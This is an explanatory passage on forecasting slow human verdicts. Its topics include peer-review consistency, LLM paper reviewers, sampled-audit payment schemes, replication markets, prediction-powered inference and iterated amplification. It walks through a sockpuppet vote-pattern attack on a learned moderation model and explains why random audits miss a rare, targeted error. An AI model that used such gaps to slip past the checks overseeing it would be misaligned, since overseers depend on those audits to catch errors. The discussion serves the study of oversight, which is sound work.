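Mean squared error avoids the problem of unknown mixtures. The best forecast for a paper is p, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The chance that two committees disagree is twice that, 2p(1 − p). The lowest possible mean squared error is therefore half the disagreement rate, whatever the mixture, which gives 0.13 for 2014. A forecaster who gave every paper a 26% chance would score 0.19. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) builds on the same quantity, under the name quadratic entropy, to rank cases by ambiguity, and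 allows for annotators who answer that a case can't be solved.

The ceiling can also reveal data leakage. If a model predicts a single committee's decisions on such papers with 95% accuracy, its inputs probably include text written after the decision, as the Strasbourg court's account of the facts was.

### Noise, shared bias and differences over values

The same p can have several causes, and whether more panels help depends on the cause.

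Part of the disagreement is random, because a paper may happen to go to a tired reviewer or to one who knows of a flaw in its method. Extra panels average this out. If each panel has an 85% chance of accepting a paper, the majority of three panels accepts it 94% of the time. If the chance is 50%, it stays 50% however many panels vote, but then neither verdict is clearly wrong.

Adding panels can make verdicts less accurate when all panels share a bias. Suppose every reviewer undervalues papers without large experiments, so a paper that deserves acceptance has a p of only 0.2. One panel rejects it 80% of the time, and a majority of three rejects it 90% of the time, so the verdicts become more consistent but more often wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine committees that pick papers by their number of references, which would agree perfectly but be useless. They add that inconsistent errors can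 be better than consistent ones, because inconsistent errors don't shut out the same type of paper every time. As with Resnick and colleagues' crowds, more judgments from the same pool don't correct a shared bias, so a team needs outside evidence, such as later outcomes or judges from a different pool.

Reviewers can also differ over values, even when they agree on every fact about a paper. One may care most about rigour and another about novelty. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that the single score hid such differences. They suggested that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the programme committee agree on how to combine the scores.

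More discussion settles only some of these disagreements. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 workers on Mechanical Turk for two tasks. One was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, though sarcasm has no formal definition. The other was to decide, using written guidelines, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers first labelled the texts alone. The system then put them in groups of three with one dissenter, and they argued by text chat over two rounds. Each worker then privately chose a final label or the option "irresolvable". The researchers analysed 308 discussions, some between two people because a member had dropped out, and counted a case as resolved only if everyone chose the same final label.

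Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members put the disagreement down to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Taste had the largest effect. The odds of resolution were about nine times lower when everyone in a group named it than when nobody did, though with a wide margin of error. But the workers named these causes after the discussion, and a group that has just failed to agree may well put it down to taste. The type of task had no significant effect, though groups resolved sarcasm cases slightly more often.

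Discussion made answers more accurate on the task with written guidelines. Workers who reconsidered alone did not improve, and neither did those who were told only that others disagreed, so the arguments themselves seem to have caused the improvement. When two workers initially disagreed with a third, the group was about as likely to leave the case open or move to the third worker's view as to settle on the original majority's.

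Other experiments on questions with right answers show larger gains. In *Cicero* (2018), discussion over several turns raised individual workers' accuracy on a word-association game from 66.7% to 98.8%. Radiologists in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* settled 88% of their disagreements about images within two rounds. Discussion also increased the number of positive readings for every finding but one, so an audit that compared quick readings with the panel's would find too few positives in the quick readings on average.

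Questions of value are harder to settle. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separate ambiguity, where a case lacks context, from disagreement, where people apply different criteria. They add context to the ambiguous cases and send each contested case to a discussion that must both resolve it and produce a guideline for similar cases. Among the most uncertain 10% of cases, disagreement fell by 22.2% when people judged how similar two words were, but by only 11.2% when they judged whether a comment was toxic.

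On questions such as toxicity, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that differences linked to people's politics, background or experience are informed views and should count as such. Averaging more panels won't remove these differences. It will estimate more precisely how the pool divides, but the result depends on who is in the pool. A majority vote hides the minority's view entirely, as *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* points out. When a team predicts a single overseer's judgments, other people's values matter less, but the overseer's own values may still conflict on the same case.

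### One panel or several

A team with 1,000 hours for five-hour verdicts can judge 200 cases once, 100 cases twice or about 67 cases three times. When disagreement between verdicts is random, judging more cases is usually better for training than judging the same cases again.

Cortes and Lawrence's variances can be used to illustrate this. Suppose that the predictor's inputs explain half of what reviewers agree on, which leaves 0.64 of the shared variance unexplained, and that each extra verdict adds independent noise of 1.27. If the team judges n cases k times each and averages the verdicts, the error variance of the fitted weights is proportional to

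(0.64 + 1.27/k) / n

| Plan | Error variance, relative to the first plan |
|---|---|
| 200 cases judged once | 1.00 |
| 100 cases judged twice | 1.34 |
| 67 cases judged three times | 1.67 |

A second verdict on an old case only reduces noise, while a verdict on a new case also adds an example. The advantage of new cases shrinks if cases take a lot of work to prepare. If assembling the material takes as long as one deliberation, judging fewer cases twice works as well as judging more cases once. The advantage also disappears when the verdict itself matters, as it does to an author whose paper is under review.

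The team has to repeat many cases to measure the ceiling precisely, which is expensive. If it repeats 20 cases and finds 74% agreement, the margin of error is about plus or minus 19 percentage points. Even with the 166 papers reviewed twice in 2014, the margin was nearly seven points.

Agreement among the members of one panel seems to overstate the reliability of the panel's verdicts, though measuring it avoids the expense of a second panel. Cortes and Lawrence calculated a correlation of 0.50 from the variances of f and e and compared it with the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores. But 0.50 is the correlation the model implies for two single reviewers. Averages over three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75 if the reviewers' opinions are independent, so the committees agreed less than the model implies.

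*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) suggests why models fitted only to final review scores can underestimate how often two committees would disagree. Reviewers on a committee read one another's comments and move closer together before their scores become final, and such a model treats this convergence as agreement about the paper's quality. Huang used 134,912 public reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR to simulate how often two committees would disagree, and tested the method on the NeurIPS experiments. With four reviewers per paper, as was usual at NeurIPS in 2021, the simulation gave 21.9% disagreement, while the experiment had found 26.6% among papers that reached a decision. For ICLR from 2017 to 2025, the estimate is 20–25%, with no clear trend after adjusting for changes in withdrawal rates. These estimates are exploratory, because Huang wrote the analysis plan after fitting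 the models, and the NeurIPS test suggests they are too low.

A team might prefer to use its repeats on the cases most likely to divide people, but it would have to identify them in advance. Schaekermann and colleagues asked their workers to guess, before any discussion, whether others would agree with them. The workers were right 61% of the time on the task with guidelines, against 50% by chance, but did no better than chance on sarcasm. Repeats chosen for likely disagreement also can't be used to estimate the ceiling, which requires a random sample.

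### Automated reviewers

Researchers now ask language models to review papers, then check the results against human reviewers' decisions. How to interpret the results depends on whether researchers also compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) tests an Automated Reviewer on accept-or-reject decisions and compares it with the human committees of NeurIPS 2021. It scores both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer gets right, so a program that rejects everything scores only 0.5. On papers from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the Automated Reviewer scored 0.691 and the committees 0.660. On later papers, the scores were 0.660 and 0.663. Neither difference between the reviewer and the committees is statistically significant.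 The model's small drop after the cutoff could be due to chance, or the model could have memorized some of the earlier decisions.

The result supports the claim that the model predicts a committee about as well as another committee would. It doesn't show that the model is as accurate as possible, since the best possible predictor should beat a second committee. It also doesn't show whether the model has good judgment of its own or shares the reviewers' biases.

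*Style over Substance?* (2026) tests models on 504 submissions to ICLR 2026. For each paper, the researchers held out one human reviewer and compared that reviewer's score, and the model's, with the average of the remaining human scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, the held-out humans 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. Claude's lead could come partly from staying near the middle of the scale, which avoids the large misses that individual opinion causes in a human reviewer's scores. Goldberg's equations similarly avoided the clinicians' inconsistency.

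The same study also used the models' scores to predict which papers ICLR accepted, but it had only one decision for each paper. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, Claude scored the accepted paper higher 71% of the time. Without a second committee's decisions on the same papers, it is impossible to tell how close that is to the best possible figure. The study warns that agreement with human reviewers does not rule out systematic linguistic bias.

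*Review Arcade* (2026) shows why comparing a model with a simple baseline matters as much as comparing it with human reviewers. The best language model's average error against the human scores was 0.65, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper the same score. The correlation between human reviewers was only 0.264, and they agreed much more on rejected papers than on accepted ones, in line with Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion. In one setting the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but this did not hold reliably for papers whose acceptance decisions were still unknown, which are the ones a conference would need help with.

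Older papers can be an easier test than they seem, because their reviews and decisions may be in the models' training data. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares models' ratings with human ratings for papers from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023, whose reviews and decisions had been public for more than two years.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' reviews with the final decisions on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The models' ratings did not separate papers chosen for a talk from those chosen for a poster. According to the paper, such decisions also reflect discussion and limits on space. A second committee might have picked different talks, in which case there would be little for a model to predict.

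*APRES* (2026) assembled committees of language models, treated each committee's top-rated quarter of papers as accepted, and measured how often pairs of committees disagreed. Many pairs disagreed less than the human committees' 23% and 25.9%, though some pairs from different model families agreed less than random committees would. *APRES* interprets this consistency as a sign that the models give a more reliable signal of quality. Agreement alone doesn't establish that, because committees that rated papers by counting references would be even more consistent, and models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes.

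| Study | What the model had to match | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* | Accept-or-reject decisions | Agreement between the NeurIPS 2021 committees |
| *Style over Substance?*, scores | Average of the other reviewers | One held-out reviewer |
| *Style over Substance?*, decisions | A single decision per paper | None |
| *Review Arcade* | Human scores | Correlation between reviewers |
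| *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* | A single decision per paper | None for the decisions |
| *APRES* | Other committees of models | Disagreement between the NeurIPS committees |

A model's errors can also be sorted by whether the human judges agreed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* tested Gemini 3 Flash on 150 Reddit posts and found 52 errors against the experts' consensus. The model was wrong on 46% of the posts on which two experts had disagreed and 26% of those on which they had agreed. Errors on the disputed posts may be mostly noise in the consensus labels. The 23 errors on the other posts are worth checking first, because the model is more likely to have missed something there.

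The human standard is also changing. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. If that share has grown, a model that agrees with reviewers in 2026 is partly matching the output of other language models, and agreement between two reviewers may no longer come from two independent readings of the paper.

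## Forecasts settled by judging a random sample of cases

NeurIPS drew papers at random to measure how consistent its committees were. An overseer can also use a random draw to pay for forecasts. People or programs forecast the verdict on every case, a trusted judge then decides a few cases drawn at random, and the overseer pays only for the forecasts on those few. Because the draw comes after the forecasts, nobody knows which cases will count, so forecasters have a reason to forecast all of them well.

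Suppose a forecaster says that the verdict will be "yes" with probability p. If the judge decides the case, the organiser pays M × (1 − (v − p)²), where v is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let s be the chance that the judge decides the case and q the forecaster's real belief. The forecaster then expects to receive

s × M × [1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²]

This is highest when p = q, whatever the value of s, so rare judging gives forecasters no reason to misreport. But it weakens their incentive to research each case carefully, because extra research is worth s × M times the reduction in squared error it brings. M therefore has to grow as s shrinks to preserve that incentive.

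If the judge decides 5% of the cases and each forecaster should expect $5 per case, the organiser has to pay each forecaster an average of $100 per judged case. With 1,000 cases and ten forecasters, the total is 50 × 10 × $100, or $50,000, the same as paying each forecaster $5 for every case. The forecasters still have to work on all 1,000 cases, but the judge, at five hours per verdict, spends 250 hours instead of 5,000.

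Much of the $50,000 also pays for no effort, because under the formula above somebody who answers 50% every time still collects three quarters of M. In Ought's experiment, the best algorithm's squared error on political statements was only 0.014 lower than that of a constant 50%. That improvement would earn $1.40 extra on a judged case when M is $100, or 7 cents per case forecast. The organiser gets more effort for the money by paying for improvement over some baseline, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. But these payments can be negative, so people may want a fixed fee as well before they take part.

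Luck also matters. If a person forecasts only 20 cases, there is a 36% chance that the judge decides none of them. A company or program that forecasts thousands can ignore this risk.

### From comment threads to research

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a version for online discussions before the alignment researchers did. Buterin (2015), in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets*, imagined a Reddit on which every upvote or downvote is a bet in a market about that one comment. Whoever posts a comment must open its market by betting that the comment is good. In 99% of cases, the market only affects how prominently the site shows the comment. A panel scores the other 1%, and bettors win or lose according to how well they predicted the score. Buterin also considered having the panel cover every comment, with only a few members looking at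 each, or making review more likely for comments that attract more betting.

Christiano proposed a version without betting a year later, in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (2016), and called it virtual moderation. A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments, and a machine-learning model predicts what the moderator would decide about the rest. The model relies mainly on users' votes, so a vote counts only as far as that user's votes help predict the moderator's decisions. Christiano did not think models in 2016 could judge a comment from its text, so the scheme would not work without signals from the community.

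A commenter soon found an attack. The attacker registers several fake accounts, or sockpuppets, and finds or writes comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern, some always upvoting and others always downvoting, until the model associates the pattern with hiding. The attacker can then get any comment hidden by voting on it in the same pattern.

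Christiano replied that the learning algorithm has a regret bound, a guarantee that its predictions over any sequence of cases are nearly as good as if it had given all the fake accounts zero weight, so fake votes can't do much harm on average. But he accepted that attackers control content as well as votes, that their posts make the prediction problem harder, and that the scheme would give people a new reason to write poor posts that are hard to detect. The commenter added that an attacker could produce so much spam that ordinary users grew tired of voting on it, leaving the model with only fake votes to learn from. Christiano answered that a forum has to limit fake accounts under any system, for example by charging for new ones.

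The guarantee also covers only the average error. An attacker who gets one rival's comment hidden causes a single error among thousands. If the moderator reviews a random 1% of comments, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks this one, and the measured error rate hardly changes even if someone does. Random sampling is good for estimating how common errors are, but it is unlikely to catch a rare error aimed at one person. A right of appeal would help that person more.

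Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, suggested combining the two proposals because they were so similar. Users would vote as before, a model would set the opening odds, and anyone who thought the model was wrong could bet against it. This would reduce what the forum had to pay to attract good forecasts. Requiring users to bet on their own comments would also make the sockpuppet attack expensive, since the attacker would lose money on every comment the moderator hid. Christiano agreed that this deposit solved the security problem, but saw no need to give the model a special role, because programs can place bets like anyone else. Other commenters thought that a deposit would drive away most contributors and that a betting market would complicate the site.

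In 2018 Buterin made a narrower proposal, for filtering out spam and scams. People bet at even odds on the verdict of a moderator he calls Doug, who has time to look at fewer than one post in 10,000. If Doug doesn't look at a post, everyone who bet on it gets their money back. According to *Curating content with prediction markets*, a forum post about the proposal, Buterin thought the main obstacles were technical, because blockchains were slow, expensive and hard to use.

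The stakes required look like a bigger obstacle. Somebody who is 90% sure that a post is a scam and bets $1 on it at even odds gains 80 cents on average if Doug reviews the post. If Doug reviews only one post in 10,000, the expected gain is 0.008 cents. To expect a gain of one cent, the bettor has to tie up $125 on that post for a day or two, and somebody has to take the other side. Very sparse judging therefore needs either large stakes or a rule that makes review more likely as the bets grow. Buterin proposed such a rule as an option.

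Buterin also warned that Doug, as the judge, could bet against the crowd and then rule in his own favour, so a single moderator has more opportunity for abuse in this scheme than in ordinary moderation. He proposed replacing Doug with a large group that votes in public, which would be more predictable and would find it harder to conspire. Such a group is slow, but that matters little if it rarely has to decide anything. The judge should not control the draw either, since he could then pick the cases with the most money at stake. Buterin would not use the scheme for matters of opinion, where he wanted votes to express what the community thinks and not its guess about a moderator's ruling.

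Ozzie Gooen, who was building a forecasting platform at the time, generalised the idea the same year as *prediction-augmented evaluation*. In his example, Samantha is an excellent reviewer of research papers but has limited time. Forecasters get a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews ten drawn at random. After several rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the forecasters are and whose forecasts deserve more weight. Samantha can spend 40 hours on each of the ten papers in the time it would take her to review all 100 at four hours each, so the forecasters are predicting a better verdict than she could have given on every paper.

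Gooen didn't expect traditional markets to work at this scale, because the scheme would need thousands of markets, each with its own subsidy. He preferred to have people state a probability and move on. The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets for a related purpose, in which historians would evaluate a random few of today's papers in about 30 years. Traders could sell their positions before then instead of waiting for the verdict.

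### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, writes "epistemic spot checks", in which she researches some of a book's claims to test how far the book can be trusted. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) reports the results of a project that year in which a team asked forecasters to predict her conclusions about *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. The team called the project an exploration rather than an experiment because it changed the design as it went along.

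Van Nostrand picked ten claims from the book, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than the continent's did, and spent three minutes on each before recording a first guess. Each answer was a probability distribution, from 0% to 100%, over how confident she expected to be in the claim after ten more hours of research. Nineteen forecasters, recruited mostly through a mailing list, then predicted the answers she would give after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. They received a base sum plus a payment based on how much they improved on the group's average forecast.

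A random number generator then picked eight of the ten claims, and Van Nostrand researched those eight in six hours. The team scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to her final answer, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores far below 0.

| Source of the forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 19 forecasters | −0.5 |
| Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses | about −4 |
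| Average of paid online crowdworkers | about −4 |

Someone who is 70% sure of something and turns out to be right scores about −0.5, while someone who gives an event only about a 5% chance scores about −4 if it happens. The forecasters therefore predicted Van Nostrand's slow judgments much better than her fast judgments did.

Several things weaken this result. There were only eight claims, and the 95% confidence intervals around the two groups' scores overlapped for most of the experiment. The crowdworkers joined after the original run, spent less effort, and did not know whose judgments they were predicting. The log score also penalizes overconfidence very severely. The team suspected that much of the gain might have come from added uncertainty, which averaging two or three people's distributions produces automatically. If so, Van Nostrand could have closed part of the gap just by making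 her first guesses less certain.

The forecasters also had some influence on the verdict. Van Nostrand read their comments, which gave sources and reasoning, before reaching her conclusions, though the team first removed explicit predictions and general opinions. For the claim about Britain's legal climate, it kept a forecaster's remark that the English Civil War had curtailed the power of the monarch and gentry, and deleted the same person's view that the claim was probably true. But a forecaster who thinks a claim is true will tend to cite evidence for it, and one who is paid for predicting the verdict gains by doing so. After her final estimates, Van Nostrand looked at the full comments and forecasts and changed nothing. This is mildly reassuring about the influence of the predictions, but not of the evidence, which she had already read. Judging half of the drawn claims without any comments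 would have measured the effect.

To test her verdicts, Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims drawn at random. For the rest, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new answers. The team found her highly consistent, though this doesn't show whether another researcher would have agreed with her. They suggested asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction, because somebody who predicts Van Nostrand accurately and still disagrees with her understands her reasoning and may know something she doesn't.

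The team estimated that a forecast from all 19 people cost 1.2 times as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of everyone's time except the organisers'. It put the benefit-cost ratio at about 72%, which means the forecasters provided roughly 86% of the information that her research did. Because the forecasts cost more than her research, no sampling rate would save money. If she judged only 5% of the claims, forecasting and judging together would cost 1.25 times as much as having her research every claim, though she would spend a twentieth of the time.

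Fewer forecasters might have been enough, because most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. If everybody's time cost the same, two forecasters would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand, and judging 5% of the claims would bring the total to about 18%. This is probably too optimistic, because on most questions the first forecaster was one of the best in the group, and later forecasters could see the running average and may have stayed close to it.

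The team also had eight of the ten claims judged, far more than 5%, which gave forecasters an 80% chance of a payment on each claim. The exploration therefore did not test whether people work carefully when almost none of their forecasts will count. The team noted that with 100 claims and the same amount of judging, it would have to raise the rewards in proportion. It had already doubled the payments once, after seeing that its scoring was too harsh on the forecasters.

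### Forecasting which findings replicate

Scientists have tried judging only a sample of cases on a much larger scale, to find out which published findings would hold up if someone repeated the study with new data. Replicating a study takes far more work than reading the paper, so researchers can test only a small share of the findings.

SCORE, which the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019, is the largest attempt to settle forecasts this way. It sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 of them (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets paid people for survey answers and ran markets where they traded assets tied to the outcomes, treating the prices as probabilities.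 repliCATS had groups discuss each claim by a fixed procedure and combined their estimates with a formula.

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues report the forecasts for 3,000 papers and compare them with 37 replications, about 1% of the total. The markets and the discussion groups both reached a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The markets classified 73% of the findings correctly and the discussion groups 68%.

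With 37 tests, each accuracy figure has a standard error of seven or eight points, and the methods' results differ by about two studies, so we can't tell which method is better. The Center for Open Science quotes 76% and 78%, which are probably too high because they come from each method's best-performing metric. Still, both groups did clearly better than a program that gave the same answer every time, which would have been right about half the time because roughly half of the findings replicated.

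Whether a replication succeeded depends on the criterion chosen, even though a replication seems more objective than a researcher's opinion. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most common criterion requires a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and by that criterion 49.3% of the papers replicated. On average the replications found effects less than half as large as the originals, so a stricter rule about effect size would have counted fewer of them as successes. Forecasters have to know which rule the organisers will apply, just as the forecasters in the exploration had to know that Van Nostrand would be the judge.

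People may also be too optimistic about findings they have heard of. In another project, forecasters bet on whether 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Market prices implied that 70% would, and answers to a survey implied 65%, but only 16 (57%) did. The 13-point gap between the market forecast and the result is weak evidence of optimism, because with only 28 experiments its standard error is about nine points. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers, and the survey's correlation could be due to chance.

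Programs have done worse than people at predicting which findings will replicate. Three SCORE teams built automated systems, one of which was a prediction market where all the traders were bots. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer and colleagues explain that they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about each claim. The systems matched the experts' range of answers modestly well but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. People's forecasts did carry information about the outcomes, but the systems evidently did not pick it up by imitating people.

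In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited the public to predict whether research claims would replicate. Teams received the results of past replications as training data and submitted a probability for each new claim. The organisers scored these forecasts by their squared error against the outcome (the Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 0.25. The results of the second and third rounds show uneven progress.

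| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims tested | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat a constant 50% | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the claims rated highest and lowest | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The last row compares the fifth of claims the teams were most confident in with the fifth they were least confident in. The table uses each team's best model, so it slightly overstates their performance. The median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. That is still well below the 0.76 that human forecasters reached in SCORE, though they forecast different claims. The Center for Open Science said after the second round that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical solution.

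The third round is an example of distribution shift. Its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, while those in the first two rounds came from SCORE. The teams' models were still nearly as good at distinguishing claims that replicated from claims that failed, but their probabilities fitted the outcomes less well. The models had been trained on rounds in which more claims replicated, which may have made their forecasts too high. This can't fully explain the worse fit, because forecasts that are uniformly ten points too high add only 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. The bigger problem seems to have been claims that failed to replicate despite very high forecasts. With only 41 claims, though, a few such cases could have caused most of the decline in fit.

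People and programs may do better together, as Dai had proposed for comment threads. Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran markets in which people traded alongside trained programs. With a few exceptions, these matched or beat markets with programs alone. This is evidence that people add something to the programs' forecasts, but it doesn't show whether adding programs improves people's forecasts.

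### The sample as a check

The cases that settle the payments also measure how often the forecasts are wrong. If the judge decides 200 randomly drawn cases and the predictor has 20 of them wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. Its standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021

or about two percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. The precision depends on the 200 and hardly at all on how many cases the sample comes from. An overseer with a million cases needs no more verdicts than one with 10,000 to reach the same precision. To halve the standard error, the judge has to decide four times as many cases.

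An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 random cases is (1 − e)^200, which falls to 5% when e is about 1.5%. An overseer who has seen 200 correct predictions can therefore rule out error rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Across a million cases, a 1.5% error rate means 15,000 errors. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of audited cases, so ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 verdicts without an error, or 15,000 hours of work at five hours each. Random audits are therefore good at detecting common failures, but ruling out rare disasters this way would take far too much of the judge's time.

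It also takes time to notice a change in the error rate. Suppose an overseer audits 200 cases a year and raises an alarm when at least five of 20 audited cases are wrong. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, collecting 20 new cases takes about five weeks, and the alarm then has a 76% chance of going off. It would have a 4% chance even if the rate had stayed at 10%. An overseer who checks the last 20 cases every week will have false alarms more often than that.

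Some of the errors found in an audit will come from the verdict rather than the prediction. At NeurIPS, even the best possible predictor would have an error rate of about 19% in an audit.

The team should also compare each prediction with the verdict before training on that case, because a model trained on the audited cases will look more accurate on them than it really is. The same verdict can then be used for both scoring and training, provided that nobody revises a forecast after the sample is drawn.

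The check works only if the judged cases resemble the rest. Researchers who choose which studies to replicate may skip those that need rare participants or expensive equipment. If forecasts are worse for such studies, the replicated ones will make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. An overseer who can have any case judged can avoid this bias by drawing cases at random. An overseer who also wants to review the most uncertain cases should leave the cases picked that way out of the estimate, or weight each case by the inverse of its probability of being chosen.

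### Correcting an average with the sample

Sometimes an overseer needs an overall figure, for example the share of posts on a platform that a panel would remove. Averaging a predictor's answers over all posts is cheap but copies the predictor's bias. Averaging the panel's verdicts on a random sample has no such bias, but it is imprecise when the sample is small. The statisticians Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published a way to combine the two in 2023, under the name *prediction-powered inference*. With N cases that have only a prediction f and n audited cases that have both a prediction and a verdict v, the estimate is

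(1/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (v − f)

The first sum is the average prediction over the cases without a verdict. The second, which corrects the first, is the average gap between verdict and prediction on the audited cases.

Suppose the predictor would remove 36% of 10,000 posts. On 200 audited posts, it removes 16 that the panel would keep and keeps four that the panel would remove. The correction is (4 − 16)/200, or minus six percentage points, so the estimated share of posts the panel would remove is 30%. The panel's verdicts alone would also give an estimate near 30%, but with a larger margin of error.

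| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 verdicts alone | 3.2 points |
| 200 verdicts and 10,000 predictions | 2.2 points |

The panel would have to judge about 415 posts to get the smaller error from verdicts alone. Judging a post takes five hours, so the predictions save more than 1,000 hours.

When predictions are mostly right, v − f is nearly always zero, so its average is precise even for a small sample. A predictor that was wrong in more than about a fifth of these cases would make the estimate worse than ignoring the predictions. A later refinement multiplies the predictions by a weight estimated from the audited cases, and this weight shrinks towards zero when the predictions are useless.

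The correction removes bias no matter how bad the predictor is, as long as the audited cases are drawn at random and the predictor has not trained on them. In the example, it shows that the predictor removes too many posts, but not which posts it wrongly removes. The overseer can honestly report that the panel would remove about 30% of the posts, but several hundred people will still have lost a post that the panel would have kept.

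## Training a model to predict amplified judgments

In *iterated amplification*, the model that predicts an overseer's verdicts also helps the overseer deliberate, whereas forecasters and statistical models usually predict the verdicts of an overseer whose way of deliberating stays the same. A person answers a hard question by asking copies of a model to answer parts of it, and developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person uses the new model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The assisted answering is *amplification* and the training is *distillation*, so the method is also called iterated distillation and amplification.

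OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. A person could ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The method assumes that the person can keep dividing the task this way and can do the smallest parts alone, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

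### One round, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method in full and tests it on five small puzzles. The training loop involves a person, H, and a model, X, and has four parts that run at the same time.

1. The team draws a question. H puts a sub-question to X, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of sub-questions writes a final answer. The team records every step.
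2. The team trains a second model, H′, on these records. H′ learns to imitate the person, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the answers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. The team trains X to give those answers directly, without asking any sub-questions.

At the start X answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. Its answers then help the person answer slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer, and so on.

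In part 4, X learns to predict a slow judgment, the combined answer, in one step. But these judgments improve from round to round because X helps produce them. Suppose the person always combines ten sub-answers and X learns each round's answers perfectly, though in practice its learning is never perfect. After one round X does the work of one person, after two rounds the work of 11 people (a person with ten assistants), and after three rounds the work of 111 people.

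Distillation is now a common way to make cheaper models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", and notes that it can't directly improve the best models because the teacher has to exist already. In amplification, the teacher is the student working with a person and given more time. This helps only if the combination answers better than the student does alone.

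Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to *expert iteration*, which is used to train programs that play Go, chess and shogi, such as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In these programs, a neural network takes a board position and suggests moves. A slow search uses the network to explore many possible continuations and find a better move. The program then trains the network to predict the result of the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

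The main difference is that a game has a score. If the search misjudges a type of position, the program loses games, and training on the results corrects the mistake. In amplification, the only standard is the way the person splits questions and combines answers. A mistake the person doesn't notice becomes training data for the next model.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues chose puzzles with exact answers so they could measure errors. A hand-written algorithm took the place of the human, H, and split each question by a fixed rule.

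| Puzzle | Question | How the algorithm split it | Queries to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Follow the item through half the shuffles, then through the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a chain of definitions? | Look up its definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
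| Wildcard search | What does a function add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the next point on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to an item's group? | Find a point on the way to the labelled item and ask about that | 20,000 |

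For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly without seeing any correct answers to the full questions.

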